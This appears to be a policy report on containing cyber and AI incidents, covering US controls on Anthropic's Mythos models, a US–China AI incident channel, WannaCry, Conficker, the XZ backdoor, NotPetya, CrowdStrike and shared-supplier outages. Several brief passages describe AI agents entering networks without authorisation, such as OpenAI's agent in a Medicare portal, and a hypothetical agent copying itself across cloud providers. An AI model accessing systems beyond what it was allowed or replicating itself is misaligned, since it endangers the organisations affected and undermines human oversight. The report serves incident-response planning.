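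Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures, classes the US order as an export restriction. The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans, which a ban on exporting masks would not do. Defenders kept some access because some early users could still use the older Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments.

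Access then widened but remained under American control. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic planned to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the British institute, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, describes fears of a growing "protectionist" trend. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision.

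The United States has a reason to share these models that is similar to the Federal Reserve's reason to lend dollars abroad. American banks and hospitals run software written in Europe, so a flaw that European engineers could have found with Mythos may harm Americans. Sharing also carries risk, because a stolen account could give an attacker the same tool. Governments could deal with much of that risk by agreeing on conditions in advance, such as approved staff, monitored use and access limited to defensive work. These conditions would protect the United States much as collateral protects a lender of dollars. An ally that had met them would know before a crisis whether it could rely on the model.

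### The US–China incident channel

Rivals have less reason to trust each other with models or computing power, but they can still gain from exchanging warnings. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries set up a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report.

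Suppose an agent run by an American developer breaks into the network of a Chinese hospital. Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate American attack. The US government could use a hotline to tell them quickly that the break-in was an accident and how to stop the agent. But the developer first has to notice the break-in and report it to the US government, where officials have to decide whether it is serious enough to pass on. A hotline would not have helped OpenAI notice its agent in the Australian Medicare portal any sooner.

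In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the United States and China would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He expects unauthorised access by an AI agent to be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer messages and reveal less about each country's laboratories, while Triolo's would catch more incidents early and give officials more practice using the channel.

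That practice matters because a government may not answer when relations are bad. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon it said was spying, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI crisis comes. Routine contact, such as a monthly test message between named technical staff, would be an easy way to start that habit.

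Progress since September has mostly been further promises. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

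By the start of December, neither government had publicly reported using the channel. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month in Miami, after a dispute over new American chip rules that China called "economic coercion".

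## How worms and hidden flaws were contained

Governments can warn each other about a cyberattack, but the people who can stop it often work for private companies or as volunteers. In 2009, rival companies worked together to cut the Conficker worm off from its author. In 2017, a security researcher halted WannaCry by registering a web address. In 2024, a software engineer investigating a half-second delay found a hidden way into Linux computers. Governments helped in each case, but people outside government did most of the early work.

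### How WannaCry spread

WannaCry used a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. The US National Security Agency had found the flaw and written code to break into computers through it, which the agency reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen code, and somebody built it into a worm. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

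Each infected computer searched its own network and random internet addresses for machines that accepted file-sharing connections. It broke into any that lacked the patch and installed a copy of the worm, which encrypted files and began its own search. Nobody had to open an email attachment, although responders at first assumed the worm had arrived in one.

The attack began at about 9 am British time on Friday 12 May. The official *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), written for the health department, cites an estimate by Europol, the European police agency, that the worm infected more than 230,000 computers in at least 150 countries within a day. That is somewhat higher than the National Audit Office's count.

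### The attack on the NHS

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them and also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The other 46 disrupted trusts reported no infection. Some shared records with an infected trust, and others had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because central advice came too late. Shutting down email made advice harder to receive and probably gave little protection, since the National Audit Office reports no case of the worm spreading through the NHS email system.

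NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of about 19,500 by adding the usual number of follow-up visits. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere, but no trust reported that the attack had harmed a patient.

The auditors found that nobody had calculated the cost. The UK government's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* later estimated it at £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost care and £73 million in computer support. The total is only a rough guide, because officials had collected no systematic data on either. They assumed that the NHS had lost 1 percent of a week's care, and estimated the computer support from the size of each organisation and how badly the attack had disrupted it.

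The health department had a plan that set out who should do what in a cyberattack, but had never tested it with local organisations. When the attack came, some hospital staff reported it to the police, and others to NHS England or NHS Digital, the agency that ran national computer systems. NHS England's emergency team heard of the attack at 1:06 pm. It declared a major incident at 4 pm but did not decide until 6:45 pm that it would lead the response. With email down at many trusts, staff shared information through WhatsApp on their own phones.

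NHS Digital had sent alerts in March and April asking trusts to patch the flaw, but it could not order them to do so, and nobody checked whether they had. It had also inspected the cyber security of 88 trusts, and none had passed. Officials set up a formal compliance check on 12 May itself, when they asked every trust to confirm by midnight that it had acted.

General emergency procedures worked better. NHS England used the same team and methods it used for other major incidents, and protected emergency care first. Twenty of the 25 infected trusts that ran acute hospitals kept treating urgent patients throughout the weekend.

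### Skill, preparation and luck

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who tracked malicious software for a security company, was on holiday that Friday. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), written under the name MalwareTech, he describes coming home from lunch at about 2:30 pm and finding a government-run information-sharing site full of reports from hospitals. So many hospitals had gone down at once that he doubted staff opening malicious emails could be the cause. He got a copy of the worm from a fellow researcher and ran it on an isolated test machine. The worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and he registered the address.

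Hutchins did not know this would stop the worm. Many malicious programs take instructions from web addresses, and he had registered several thousand of them in the previous year. Once he owned an address, he could count the infected computers that contacted it and help warn their owners. He expected to do the same with WannaCry.

Each copy of the worm tried to connect to the address before encrypting anything, and shut down if the connection succeeded. Hutchins thinks the worm's creators meant this as a defence against researchers. Some researchers use test systems that answer every request, even for an address that does not exist, so an answer would suggest that the worm was running in such a system and should reveal nothing. But the creators had used one fixed address, so once Hutchins owned it, every copy that could reach it shut down.

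Hutchins learned this only gradually. A colleague who examined the code told him, wrongly, that registering the address had set off the encryption. Another researcher had posted the opposite on Twitter. Hutchins ran the worm again and nothing happened. He then blocked the connection on his test machine, and the worm encrypted the machine's files.

Finding the address within hours took skill, and the response also relied on preparation, since a routine for registering it and servers to receive the traffic were already in place. But it was luck that the worm contained such a check at all. Without it, the same skill and preparation would have produced little more than a map of the infections.

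According to the official reports, the worm's kill switch was activated in the evening, but by Hutchins's account he had registered the web address that triggered it before 6:23 pm. The worm had therefore probably stopped locking most newly infected computers before NHS England decided who was in charge.

Nobody can say exactly what would have happened otherwise. By mid-September, officials had identified 21 more trusts whose systems had contacted the address without being locked. Some of these contacts may have come from security staff investigating the worm. If all 21 were infections, the number of locked-out trusts would have risen from 34 to 55, and the worm would also have reached others. Of the 34 trusts it locked out, 29 were in two regions it hit early in the day.

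It also helped that the attack began on a Friday. Most family doctors close at weekends, which gave technicians time to patch 3,486 practices by Sunday evening, before staff returned on Monday. They could do this because Microsoft had written the patch two months earlier. But NHS England's computer staff had no on-call arrangements and came in voluntarily. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the NHS had been "lucky" in the timing and the quick discovery of the switch, according to Public Finance's *NHS ‘lucky’ WannaCry attack happened on a Friday in summer* (2018).

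The switch was also fragile. Hutchins warned that anyone could remove the check and release the worm again. On 15 May a security company found a version that used a different address, and the company registered that address too, as described in Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017). Other hackers flooded Hutchins's address with traffic, apparently to knock it offline and let the worm resume. The switch also could not protect a computer that was unable to reach the address, so a hospital that disconnected an infected network from the internet, a sensible precaution against most attacks, would have lost that protection. In August 2018, a variant of WannaCry stopped production at several factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whose affected machines lacked the patch.

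### The Conficker Working Group

The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. It did little visible damage at first. Its purpose was to build a botnet, a network of infected computers that one person can control remotely. In February 2009, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, put the number of infected computers at between 1.5 million and 10 million.

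The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 members of the group that fought the Conficker worm. Every day, each infected computer calculated a new list of 250 web addresses and tried all of them for instructions. The worm's author could calculate the list in advance and register one of the addresses to send instructions from. But researchers who had taken the code apart could do the same calculation and register or block the addresses first. They could not use those addresses to make infected computers remove the worm, because its author had protected its instructions with encryption.

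Blocking 250 addresses a day required help from the registries, the organisations that manage endings such as .com and .org. Security companies, internet registrars and researchers started a mailing list on 28 January 2009, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009). Route Fifty (2011) reported that the group grew to more than 30 companies, registrars, universities and government agencies. Many members sold competing security products.

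The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 domain endings, many of which belonged to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to block them. Each infected computer tried only 500 of the 50,000, so an author who controlled one address would reach about 1 percent of the machines that day. If the defenders missed 100 addresses, or 0.2 percent, and the author registered them all, the author could regain about 63 percent of the botnet in a day (1 − 0.99^100).

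Members told The Rendon Group that they had kept the botnet out of the author's hands, which was true of most of the infected machines but not all. The author had already moved nearly a million computers to the new version, which could also pass updates directly between infected machines without using a web address. In April 2009, the author used these computers to install programs that sent spam and sold fake antivirus software. Some members suspected that the 50,000 addresses had been partly a distraction.

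The group also left most victims infected. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 million and 13 million computers still carried its early versions. The group could block an address if one registry agreed, but cleaning the computers required action from millions of owners, many of whom did not know their machines were infected. Containment therefore had to continue indefinitely, and it had already lasted almost a year when ICANN (2010) reviewed it.

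### The XZ backdoor

XZ Utils is a free data-compression program included in most versions of Linux. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2022, several people, probably using false identities, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed him to share control. Collin replied that he had been struggling with his mental health and that the project was an unpaid hobby. A contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had been sending useful changes since 2021, gradually took over much of the work and gained the power to publish new versions.

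In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version of XZ with a backdoor, a hidden way around a computer's security. Most of the malicious code was disguised as test data. The script that activated it was in the package that Linux distributors downloaded but not in the project's public code, where other programmers might have noticed it. On some versions of Linux, the program that administrators use to log in remotely loads part of XZ. On those machines, anyone holding a secret key could have run commands without a password.

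Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring its performance on a test version of Linux. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He also remembered odd error messages from a few weeks before, and traced both problems to XZ. He alerted security staff at the Linux distributor Debian and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the release. The main distributors quickly withdrew the affected versions.

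Freund was lucky to be measuring something that the backdoor slowed down, although most people would have ignored half a second. But preparation limited the damage, because distributors such as Debian and Fedora put new software into test versions for weeks or months before giving it to ordinary users. The backdoor had therefore not reached their stable releases. That delay would have limited the damage no matter who had found the backdoor, but the same practice can also slow down an urgent patch.

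The XZ case only weakly supports the claim that open code is safe because many people can inspect it. Nobody is known to have noticed the backdoor by reading the code, and a backdoor that caused no delay might still be undiscovered.

### Why private responders led

Private responders had most of the information and control needed to handle these emergencies. Security companies and researchers had copies of the worms and data on infected computers. Microsoft could change Windows, registries could block web addresses, and distributors could withdraw a version of XZ. Government agencies also have staff who can analyze worms, but they would still have needed the companies to act on their findings.

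Governments supplied information, people and credibility. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre ran the site where Hutchins read the first reports. It also made sure other defenders did not mistake his servers for the criminals', and used his data to warn British victims. The FBI and the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, helped him warn victims in other countries. NHS Digital sent 54 staff to hospitals.

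A state can also authorise actions that would be illegal for anyone else. In 2021, a US court allowed the FBI to delete attackers' backdoors from hundreds of American email servers without first asking the owners. A volunteer who did the same could be prosecuted for hacking, even if every owner would have welcomed the help. This legal risk helps explain why private groups are much better at blocking addresses than at removing infections.

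### The limits of volunteer defence

Researchers can face legal risk even when they don't access other people's computers, because receiving traffic from infected machines means handling victims' data. In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy reduces the risk but does not bind private plaintiffs or other countries.

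Exhaustion is harder to fix by changing the law. Hutchins spent part of his holiday and most of a night on WannaCry. Members of the Conficker group recommended treating such work as a "long term battle" from the start, rotating responsibilities, and hiring two or three people to keep track of tasks. In the XZ case, the attacker gained control by offering to share a tired maintainer's workload.

Volunteers are also free to stop. In late 2008 the security company FireEye began registering the addresses that a botnet called Srizbi used, a method that the Conficker group later used on a larger scale. Nobody had hired FireEye to protect the public, and it stopped after about two weeks because it could not afford to continue. The criminals then regained control of the botnet.

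Defenders of informal networks reply, with good evidence, that these networks are faster than official ones. Hutchins got a copy of WannaCry from a friend within hours, and public posts on Twitter helped him correct his colleague's mistake. Staff and national bodies told the National Audit Office that WhatsApp had worked well, although it was not an official channel. If a government had required volunteers to seek approval before sharing such information, it would probably have slowed them down.

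But a fast network can miss the people who most need a warning. The Rendon Group recommended an official procedure for alerting the US government because relying on personal contacts was "not sufficient or prudent". Personal trust can also be misplaced, as with Jia Tan, who earned it through more than two years of useful work. And volunteers, however many or skilled, could not make a hospital install a patch. It is better to leave informal networks free to share information and make official bodies responsible for reaching every victim and checking that each has acted.

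### Who would respond to an AI incident

Suppose an AI agent copies itself to rented computers at five cloud companies. Its developer would know the most about the model, and the cloud companies could suspend the accounts, much as registries blocked Conficker's addresses. Outside evaluators could study the agent's behaviour, and government institutes could test countermeasures and warn other agencies. The legal duties of these four groups are uneven in 2026.

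| Responder | What it could contribute | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Records of the agent's actions; changes to the model or its withdrawal from their own servers | The EU requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks and report incidents; California requires the largest to follow their own published safety frameworks and report critical incidents |
| Cloud companies | Suspending accounts and preserving evidence | The EU requires them to secure their own services and report significant incidents; they have no general duty to search for a customer's stray agent |
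| Outside evaluators | Independent analysis of what the agent did and whether a fix works | Usually none, apart from any contract |
| Government institutes | Testing models, advising ministers and passing on warnings | A public role, but Britain's AI Security Institute cannot compel a developer to give it access |

None of these duties clearly makes anyone responsible for coordinating the five cloud companies. The companies would have reasons to cooperate, including their reputations and their contracts with customers. But a company might hesitate to suspend a paying customer on a rival's word, especially if a hospital's service ran on the same account. The Conficker group had weeks to solve a similar problem with registries, but an agent that copies itself every few hours would leave much less time.

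Volunteers would also start with less information. WannaCry left a copy of itself on every computer it infected, so Hutchins could study it without asking anyone's permission. Outsiders usually cannot examine a model that runs only on its developer's servers, or the records of what its agents did. METR published its account of the attack on Hugging Face six weeks after the attack began, and such an investigation depends on the developer's cooperation. Government institutes also depend on that cooperation, and in September the British institute did not get early access to Mythos 5.1.

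Some of this could be arranged cheaply in advance. Governments could pay evaluators a retainer to investigate incidents and require developers to give the evaluators the necessary records. They could also protect cloud companies from lawsuits if they suspend an account in good faith after a verified warning. A small permanent staff, like the one the Conficker volunteers wanted, could keep a list of people at each company with the authority to suspend an account at night, and call them regularly to check that they answer.

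## Failures that spread through one supplier

Many organisations depend on the same cloud companies that could help contain a stray AI agent. Customers usually choose such a supplier for good reasons, often because it is more reliable than anything they could build themselves. But when many of them choose the same one, a whole country can be exposed to a single fault.

### What sharing a supplier does to risk

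Suppose ten firms each fail on 1 percent of days. If their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail on any given day is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, which in practice means never. If every failure is caused by a breakdown at one shared supplier, all ten fail together on 1 percent of days, or three to four times a year.

| | Independent failures | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms failing per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
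| Chance that at least one fails on a given day | 9.6 percent | 1 percent |
| Chance that all ten fail on a given day | 10^-20 | 10^-2 |

The average is the same because it depends only on each firm's own chance of failing (10 × 0.01). A regulator who checked the firms one at a time would therefore miss the difference. A regulator who counted the days on which at least one firm failed would even see an improvement, from about 35 a year to fewer than four.

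Even if the supplier caused only a tenth of the failures, by breaking down on 0.1 percent of days, all ten firms would fail together about once every 2.7 years.

Ten simultaneous failures are usually worse than ten separate ones, because patients can go to another hospital only if one is working. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of firms down, so ten failures at once do 100 times the harm of one. The expected harm is then about nine times as high with the shared supplier as with independent failures.

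Sharing may still be the right choice if the supplier is more reliable. Suppose each firm would fail on 1 percent of days on its own, but the supplier fails on only 0.1 percent. The firms then suffer a tenth as many failures, and sharing reduces the total harm unless losing all ten at once is more than 100 times as bad as losing one. That is unlikely for ten law firms but could well be true for the ten hospitals of one city. Each hospital, however, counts only its own losses when it chooses a supplier.

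### NotPetya and the copy in Ghana

The attackers behind NotPetya reached their victims through M.E.Doc, a program that hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian businesses used for accounting and taxes. They broke into the developer's update system and hid a backdoor in several updates during the spring of 2017. On 27 June they used the backdoor to release the worm.

NotPetya then spread through each company's internal network by exploiting the same Windows flaw as WannaCry. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched machine could infect many patched ones. Multinational companies with an office in Ukraine lost computers on other continents. NotPetya demanded a ransom, but paying was useless because the attackers had built no working way to recover the files.

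*The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) describes how the attack hit Maersk, a shipping company that had installed M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odesa. Maersk's domain controllers, about 150 servers that store who may log in to what, each had a copy of the same data, so staff could use any of them to restore any other. Nobody had planned for losing them all at once. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

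The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, and nobody in that office had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the drive to a colleague, who took it to the recovery team in England. Maersk's chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. They did much of the company's work by hand in the meantime, and shipping volume fell by only about 20 percent.

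The 150 copies would have protected Maersk well against independent failures, such as a fire in one server room, but they gave little more protection than a single copy against a worm that could reach all of them. One backup that staff deliberately kept offline would have preserved a copy without depending on a chance power cut.

The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Greenberg. The government never published its method. Greenberg also lists losses for six large companies, from $870 million at the drug maker Merck to $129 million at Reckitt Benckiser, which total only about $2.3 billion. Even these figures are uncertain, since Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. The true total may be below or above $10 billion, because most of the smaller Ukrainian victims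 never published their losses.

Some insurers refused to pay. Zurich rejected a claim of about $100 million from the food company Mondelez, citing a clause that excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. Merck's insurers made a similar argument. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck in 2021 and 2023, reasoning that such clauses applied to military action, not to a cyberattack on a company outside the conflict. Mondelez settled in 2022 and Merck in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack.

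Insurers had reason to worry about losses that come all at once, because they pay for one client's loss out of other clients' premiums. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A government that counts on private insurance to pay for recovery from a large attack may therefore find that the attack is not covered.

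### CrowdStrike and 8.5 million crashed computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches for attacks from deep inside Windows, where an error can stop the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 the company sent its customers a small file describing new attack techniques. The file required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to check the 21st, it read memory past the end of the data, and Windows crashed.

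CrowdStrike's earlier tests had missed the mismatch because previous files accepted any value in the last position, so the software never tried to read one there. A fault in the company's automatic checker then let the new file through. Customers could delay new versions of the program but not files of this type, which CrowdStrike sent to everybody at once.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million devices had crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could receive the correction. Somebody had to start each of these machines in a special mode, delete the file and restart the machine. If the disk was encrypted, they also had to type in a 48-digit recovery key. At 15 minutes each, repairing all 8.5 million devices this way would have taken more than 1,000 years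 of full-time work.

The 8.5 million devices were under 1 percent of all Windows machines, but the damage was large because hospitals, banks and airlines were particularly likely to buy this kind of protection. The insurance analytics company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

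### How an attack differs from an accident

In both cases the harm came through software that customers trusted and could not easily have refused. The cases differed mostly in what happened afterwards. CrowdStrike wanted its customers' computers to work again, knew which file was to blame and published instructions within hours. The data on the crashed machines was intact. The attackers behind NotPetya had designed it to destroy data, and they kept access to M.E.Doc's servers until Ukrainian police seized the equipment a week later.

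An attacker can also choose when to strike and which safeguards to disable first, so past accidents are a poor guide to how bad an attack could be. The probability in the table above covers only a supplier that breaks down at random, so it doesn't account for an attacker who looks for the supplier with the most customers.

In the first hours, responders often cannot tell whether a failure is an accident or an attack. Much of what they need is the same in both cases, including offline copies, spare machines and staff who can work without computers. But treating an accident as an attack can prolong the outage, because security teams may keep healthy systems disconnected while they search for an intruder. The opposite mistake can be worse, because staff may restore systems too early and reconnect them to a network the attacker still controls.

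### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

At 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026, customers around the world began to lose access to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The disruption lasted until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, traces it to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that connect users to the service.

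Microsoft had introduced the defect in July, in a fix for another problem that it released gradually without any trouble. Its tests missed the defect because they used older servers with fewer processor cores, and the fault was worse on newer ones. Under heavy load, so many tasks waited for the same resource that the server stopped responding. On 12 November three ordinary conditions combined to produce that load. Planned maintenance had taken about 14 percent of capacity out of service, an automatic system had moved traffic from the messaging service Teams onto the same gateways, and North American demand was at its daily peak.

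A simplified example shows why this was dangerous. Suppose 100 servers can each handle 125 connections, and users need 10,000 in total. With 14 servers offline, each of the other 86 carries about 116. If Teams then adds 5 percent more connections, each carries about 122. If three more servers fail, the remaining 83 must each carry about 127, which is more than they can handle, so they soon fail too.

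Microsoft's traffic system did much the same by redirecting users from failed servers to healthy ones. More than 80 percent of the gateway servers stopped responding in under two hours, according to the preliminary findings in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*. Barriers between groups of servers should have stopped the cascade but failed because of a separate problem. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarises the final review, applies the 80 percent figure only to North America.

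Engineers took three hours to work out that the problem was disappearing servers, not rising traffic. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains that Microsoft's usual tools quickly reverse recent changes, but the faulty change was months old, so engineers had to write a new update. Each server also needed two restarts. In the example above, if only ten servers had returned, each would have faced more than 1,000 connections and crashed again. Microsoft therefore repaired large blocks of servers together, sometimes more than half a region.

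Canadian hospitals lost email in the Microsoft outage, and a British trade union described a serious impact on the health service, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Some British police forces had trouble with email and online crime reports. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* describes errors at OpenAI and Anthropic in the tools that let their AI systems read a customer's Microsoft mail. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages. It ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes.

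Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, partition the gateways and change how it reroutes Teams traffic during a failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). The last change is important because moving Teams to a second gateway was itself a safety measure. A backup that several services share can spread a failure unless it has enough capacity to serve all of them at once.

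### Grounded flights and slow payments

On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, halted departures nationwide from about 3:30 pm to 8:15 pm Eastern Time. It was the longest such stop since the attacks of September 2001. The contractor L3Harris operates the telecommunications network that the FAA uses for air traffic control.

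*FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) quotes the preliminary explanation that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. Bedford said a technician had tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and forced the change through. This set off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the network with signals. L3Harris instead emphasises an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre. Both explanations may be partly right.

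Controllers at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights had unreliable radar and radio signals, at times on both main and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026). They never lost every system, and they used the remaining ones to safely land the almost 3,500 aircraft that were in the air when the stop began, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*.

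Three days later, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, slowed online banking and payments. Customers of other banks reported problems too, but NDTV Profit found that these occurred only in dealings with Chase. A sudden rise in complaints about ten banks may therefore come from a fault at just one of them.

### Whether the outages had a common cause

The US government looked for a link between the incidents and reported none. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026), published on 18 November, rules out a coordinated attack, state-sponsored activity and any other hostile actor. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had no evidence that any of the incidents were related, according to Rediff's *Microsoft, FAA, bank outages unrelated, no hostile actor involved* (2026). The published details are consistent with that finding. Microsoft's failure began in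 its own gateway servers, and the disruption ended about four hours before the FAA stopped flights. The FAA's failure began in a telecommunications network that a contractor was upgrading.

There was also probably no general wave of failures that week. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Rob Karas, an official at the US cyber security agency CISA, said his team had compared the week's network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found them up "a little bit". This is some evidence against a general wave, although he gave no figures and such a count may treat a brief local fault the same as a national one. After a large outage, journalists also report smaller ones that they would otherwise have ignored.

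Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that AI now finds software flaws faster and that institutions are causing interruptions by taking systems down to patch them. Senator Mark Warner made a similar argument, according to WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*. The pressure to patch quickly is real, as the backlog of 2026 showed, but nobody has shown that a rush to patch AI-discovered flaws caused any of these outages. Microsoft's defect dated from July, and nobody has identified the change that introduced it as an urgent security patch. The FAA's trouble began with a hardware upgrade. Chase has released too little detail for outsiders to judge.

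Some analysts find the patching explanation plausible, but Vasant Dhar of New York University complained that "no one has fully explained anything" (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). Rajiv Garg, a business professor at Emory University, strongly suspects a common thread because so many failures came within a week, though he told FOX 5 Atlanta that he had seen no public proof (*FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial*). Independent investigators could help settle the matter, but so far the affected organisations have mostly investigated themselves (Hanson, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, 2026).

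### Supervising critical suppliers

Financial regulators traditionally supervised banks and left banks to supervise their own suppliers. That works poorly when the supplier is a cloud company, because a small bank has little power to inspect it or change the contract, and cannot see how many competitors depend on it. On 20 October 2026, a power failure at a Google data centre in London disrupted British banking apps and card payments for customers of the financial company Revolut across Europe.

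The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Under it, financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors, and plan how they would leave any supplier that supports a critical function. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use the registers to identify suppliers that would be hard to replace and whose failure would affect many firms. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

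One of the authorities leads oversight of each supplier. It can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses information or an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using its service, but that threat is hard to believe when the firms have no other supplier to switch to.

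Britain's rules for critical suppliers to financial firms took effect in January 2025. Once the Treasury names a supplier as critical, the Bank of England and two other regulators can set standards for it, require tests and incident reports, and limit the services it provides to financial firms. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet named any.

Neither set of rules could be expected to prevent the Microsoft outage. Supervisors do not test a supplier's code, and Microsoft had missed the defect for three months. Supervisors could more usefully ask whether a supplier has practised restarting most of its servers at once, which Microsoft's automatic recovery was not built to do. Both sets of rules cover services to financial firms, so they offer hospitals and police forces little direct protection.

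### One fix for everyone

A supplier with many customers can fix a flaw for all of them quickly. When a cloud company patches its own servers, every customer gets the fix without doing anything, whereas organisations that run their own systems often take months to install a patch. A large supplier can also afford security staff that a small hospital cannot. Ending all reliance on shared suppliers would replace a few large failures with many small ones, and would probably leave more old flaws unrepaired.

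A fault can spread by the same route as a fix. CrowdStrike needed to update its customers' computers within minutes to protect them from new attacks, so a faulty file crashed those computers just as quickly. Suppliers can reduce this risk by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of its customers' machines and noticed the crashes in time, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company later introduced staged releases for these files.

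Staging leaves the last customers exposed to any attack that the update would have stopped, so a supplier might reasonably take a day over a routine update but only an hour when a worm is spreading. Staging also catches only faults that appear quickly. Microsoft had released its July fix in stages, but the defect went unnoticed until an unusual load revealed it. For faults like that, customers need barriers between groups of servers and some way to work without the service.

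Using two suppliers helps if they are really separate. If each fails independently on 0.1 percent of days, both fail on one day in a million. But if each is running at 60 percent of capacity and one fails, the other would need to run at 120 percent to serve everyone, and might fail as well.

### When many banks and agencies rely on one model

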